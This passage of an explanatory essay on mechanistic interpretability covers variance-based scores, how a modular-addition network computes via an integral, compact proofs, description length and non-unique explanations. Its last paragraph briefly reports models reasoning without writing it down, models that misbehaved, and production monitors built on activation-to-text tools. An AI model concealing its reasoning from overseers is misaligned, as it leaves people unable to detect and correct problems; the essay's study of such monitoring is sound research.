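Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code. Simplifying an attention head changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java, although deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The largest gap occurred when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages.

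These experiments simplified one component of attention at a time, so they don't show how often explanations of neurons fail in this way. But any score based on variance can miss this kind of failure, because a feature that varies little in the test data hardly affects the score. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on French text and 0 on other text, plus 1 if the sentence is a question. In the test data, half of the text is French and 1% of sentences are questions. The explanation "5 on French text" has an R² of 0.998. On a French forum where half of the sentences are questions, the activations are 5 and 6, and the same explanation has an R² of −1.

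Neuroscientists have had the same problem. Friedman and colleagues mention cells in the retina that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Early experiments showed animals simple bars and grids, which could never have revealed this response.

### How neurons add by measuring an area

Modular addition avoids the problem of new inputs because researchers can test every possible sum. This makes it a good task for studying whether a close fit reveals the computation. Nanda and colleagues used sines and cosines to approximate most neurons in a network trained on this task, but Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that this did not explain how the neurons turn their inputs into the right output.

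Yip and colleagues studied a slightly different network, which adds numbers modulo 59. It has 512 neurons and also represents numbers by their sines and cosines at a few frequencies. Because it always gives equal attention to both numbers, it averages these values. For the cosines at frequency k, this gives

(cos(ka) + cos(kb)) / 2 = cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2)

The neurons' inputs contain k(a + b)/2, but the score for an answer c is again based on cos(k(a + b − c)), which contains k(a + b). The layer therefore has to double the frequency.

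For most neurons, a single frequency explained more than 96% of the variance in the value before the nonlinear function. This excellent fit doesn't explain how the frequency doubles. Adding waves of one frequency gives another wave of the same frequency, so the nonlinear function must be responsible. Earlier researchers had run a similar network on every input and confirmed that the frequency doubled, but they hadn't worked out how.

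Yip and colleagues found two regularities in the weights. Each neuron almost always has the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Its output wave is also shifted by twice as much as its input wave. If the input shift is φ, the neuron's contribution to the score for answer c is proportional to

ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ)

ReLU is the nonlinear function, which replaces negative values with zero. (The formula leaves out the factor that depends on a − b, which is the same size for all neurons with this frequency.)

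The shifts are spread around the whole circle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum of their contributions would become an integral, the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral with rectangles, one per neuron. Each neuron's shift determines where its rectangle is and, together with the inputs, how high it is. The size of the neuron's weights determines the rectangle's width.

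An invented network with 12 evenly spaced neurons shows how this works. Suppose that a + b is 0, so the correct answer is also 0. Only five neurons are active:

| Shift φ | −60° | −30° | 0° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Output weight for the correct answer | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Height of the rectangle | −0.25 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.43 | −0.25 |

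The heights add up to about 1.37. Each rectangle is 0.52 (2π/12) wide, so the total area is 0.72, close to the exact value of 0.67. For an answer half a turn away from the correct one, every output weight has the opposite sign and the score is −0.72. If a + b changes, different neurons become active, but the score for the correct answer stays between 0.64 and 0.72.

In this account, no single neuron doubles a frequency, so a perfect description of one neuron's activations would not reveal the method. Researchers can see the method only by comparing the input and output weights of many neurons.

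In the trained network, the rectangles' total area differed from the exact integral by only 3–5% on average. The researchers trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them, every neuron's main input and output frequencies matched. The error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies these 100 networks used.

### A better fit to the wrong method

The same network also shows that the formula with the higher R² can be misleading. If the integral were the whole story, the scores would follow this "pizza" formula, named after an earlier description of the algorithm:

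|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

This explains 86% of the variance in the network's scores. The "clock" formula, which Nanda and colleagues found in their network, leaves out the first factor and explains 98%. Someone who chose between them by R² would conclude that this network uses the clock method.

Yip and colleagues split the ReLU function into two parts, x/2 and |x|/2. The second part does the doubling, and the pizza formula fit its contribution with an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the clock formula. The network uses the pizza method, but something else makes its final scores look like the clock's.

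The difference comes from the second-largest frequency in each neuron, which is almost always twice the main one. The pizza method works poorly when k(a − b)/2 is close to a quarter turn, because its first factor is then close to zero and all possible answers get nearly the same score. In these cases, the second frequency raises the score of the correct answer. For most neurons, the main frequency explains more than 96% of the variance, and the second frequency is part of what remains. A researcher satisfied with that fit would have ignored a component that makes the network more reliable.

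### Weighing accuracy against length

This network has 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums. A table of every neuron's activation on every sum would have an R² of 1, and testing on new inputs couldn't show that it was memorization, because the table would already cover every possible input. But the table would have about 1.8 million entries, more than 13 times the number of weights (about 131,000) in the layer it was meant to explain.

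Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, regard prediction as necessary but not sufficient for understanding how models learn. Someone could predict a property of a new model by fitting a curve to earlier ones, without knowing what causes that property. An explanation needs to be accurate and also much shorter than a list of the facts it covers, and researchers have proposed ways to measure accuracy and brevity together.

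### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure understanding by how little computation it takes to prove a guarantee about the model, such as a minimum accuracy. Running the model on every input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding, but takes the most computation. Someone who knows how the model works can reason from the weights about many inputs at once.

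Yip and colleagues' neuron layer has 512 neurons and reads and writes vectors of 128 numbers. Checking every input takes on the order of 3,481 × 512 × 128 steps, or about 228 million. They aimed for a proof that needs on the order of 512 × 128 + 3,481 steps, or about 69,000.

The integral makes such a proof possible. The curve is never steeper than 2, so at a distance d from the point where a neuron sets the height of its rectangle, the curve and the rectangle can differ by at most 2d. The sum of these maximum differences is an upper limit on the total error for every a, b and c. For the invented network with 12 neurons, this limit is 1.6, which is useless because the whole area is only 0.67. With more neurons, the rectangles are narrower and the limit is lower. In the trained network, the proved limit was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency.

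Gross and colleagues wrote 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy for small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. They applied these strategies to models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding led to tighter guarantees.

Nobody can improve this measure with a vague explanation or a lenient scorer, but it can make good explanations look poor. Yip and colleagues proved an upper limit of 48–70% on the error, while the actual error was 3–5%. They attribute the gap to what they still don't understand, such as how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel out. A critic could reply that someone can understand why rectangles approximate an area without being able to prove a tight limit, so the score would partly measure how hard the mathematics is.

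Small errors with no pattern are a more serious obstacle. Gross and colleagues call them "structureless" and say the way they compound is a key challenge for the method. Suppose an explanation is off by 0.01 in 100 places, in random directions. The total error will typically be about 0.1, but without information about the directions, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. If the result feeds into another layer, the allowance grows again. A large language model has far more places where these errors can occur than these tiny networks do.

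### Description length

Another approach puts accuracy and length into the same unit. Suppose that someone wants to send a colleague a neuron's exact activations. They can send an explanation, followed by corrections wherever its predictions are wrong. According to the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

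Take a neuron with 3,481 activations, and suppose that each takes 10 bits to send if the colleague knows only the average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an explanation with an R² of 0.96 saves ½ · log₂(1/0.04), or about 2.3 bits, per activation. With 16 bits for each number in a formula, the lengths would be:

| Explanation | Explanation (bits) | Corrections (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
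| The average activation | 16 | 34,810 | 34,826 |
| A formula with 15 coefficients and an R² of 0.96 | 240 | 26,727 | 26,967 |
| A table of every activation | 34,810 | 0 | 34,810 |

The table fits perfectly but saves almost no bits compared with the average. A longer formula is worthwhile if the better fit saves more bits than the extra coefficients take up. Raising R² from 0.96 to 0.98 would save another half a bit per activation, or about 1,740 bits in total, enough to encode 108 more coefficients.

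That last result is also a reason for doubt, because few people would find a formula with 123 coefficients enlightening. A description can be short but unreadable, like a compressed file. The result also depends on the choice of code, since a cosine is short in trigonometric notation but very long as a list of words. Like R², the total gives little weight to rare inputs, so mentioning the questions in the French example would not improve it.

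In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) apply the principle to a network's weights instead of its activations. They note that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long, and that many of its parts would be polysemantic. Their method looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible used for any one input. For example, a component that stores the fact that the sky is blue might involve neurons in several layers, but removing it should change nothing on inputs unrelated to the sky.

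The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models with a small error, but it is hard to scale up. Braun and colleagues also cite Ayonrinde et al. (2024), among other studies, for the concern that SAEs optimize for sparsity (using few active features), which may not be a sound substitute for interpretability.

### When many explanations pass the same test

Length and accuracy would be enough to choose an explanation if one explanation always scored best on them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether one does, using networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

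They searched for circuits that gave the right answer on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the gates together computed XOR. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

An invented neuron shows how this can happen. To treat a neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off between 0 and 1:

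| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Correlation with the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | – |
| Cut-off at 0.2: OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cut-off at 0.5: copy of the first input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Cut-off at 0.8: AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

All three readings are correct for their own cut-off, and correlation barely distinguishes them.

Interventions did not narrow the candidates to a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They found 159 assignments of steps to neurons that passed every interchange intervention, with at least one for each algorithm. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one.

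There are multiple explanations partly because of the kind of explanation the researchers allowed. The formula "0.6 × first input + 0.4 × second input" predicts the invented neuron's activation exactly, so the choice between OR and AND arises only because logic gates ignore differences in strength. Graded explanations would probably eliminate many of the alternatives, though different circuits could still produce the same outputs.

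Toy networks may also allow unusually many explanations because they have spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would.

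Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the question either. In these experiments, simplicity couldn't single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that a quite different account deserves rejection just because it involves one more neuron. They discuss several other responses:

- Researchers could accept several explanations, as long as each one predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.
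- They could require an explanation to account for every state of the network, and to justify leaving any component out.
- They could require an explanation to pass many different kinds of test, instead of getting a perfect score on one.

Accepting several explanations is reasonable for predicting activations, but less satisfactory for predicting what the model will do after a change. Two algorithms that agree on every tested input can respond differently when a component fails or the input is unfamiliar.

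Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same across training runs and conditions. They cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can remain fairly consistent while the components that carry it out change. Yip and colleagues' 151 networks are a small example of such a test. The integral appeared in most of them, so it is less likely to be one of many arbitrary readings of a single network.

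A follow-up, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because it didn't correct for the thousands of comparisons it made. The paper recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is. For a neuron, this would mean testing whether the data favour "French words" over "any foreign language", not just whether "French words" scores well.

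### The retreat from complete accounts

Explaining the computation of a whole language model would mean solving these problems for millions of neurons, and researchers disagree about how realistic that is. Cammarata, who worked on the curve detector research and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He thinks many neurons in older networks seemed polysemantic because the networks' designs had flaws and the tools for studying them were weak. He reports that with better designs, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of an image classifier are easy to interpret. He presents this view as a working hypothesis.

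*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) says that Goodfire's evidence includes automatically written explanations that predict how neurons behave. The post praises the work but notes that one original motivation for this research was that models can behave in new ways in unexpected situations, including ones outside their training data. Accurate predictions on ordinary text are only indirect evidence of how models behave in those situations.

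Two leading teams have moved away from seeking complete accounts of how models work. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team's main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

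Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Anthropic also needs to investigate cases where its models misbehaved, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" at the time. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have proved more feasible than a full explanation, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them in production. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
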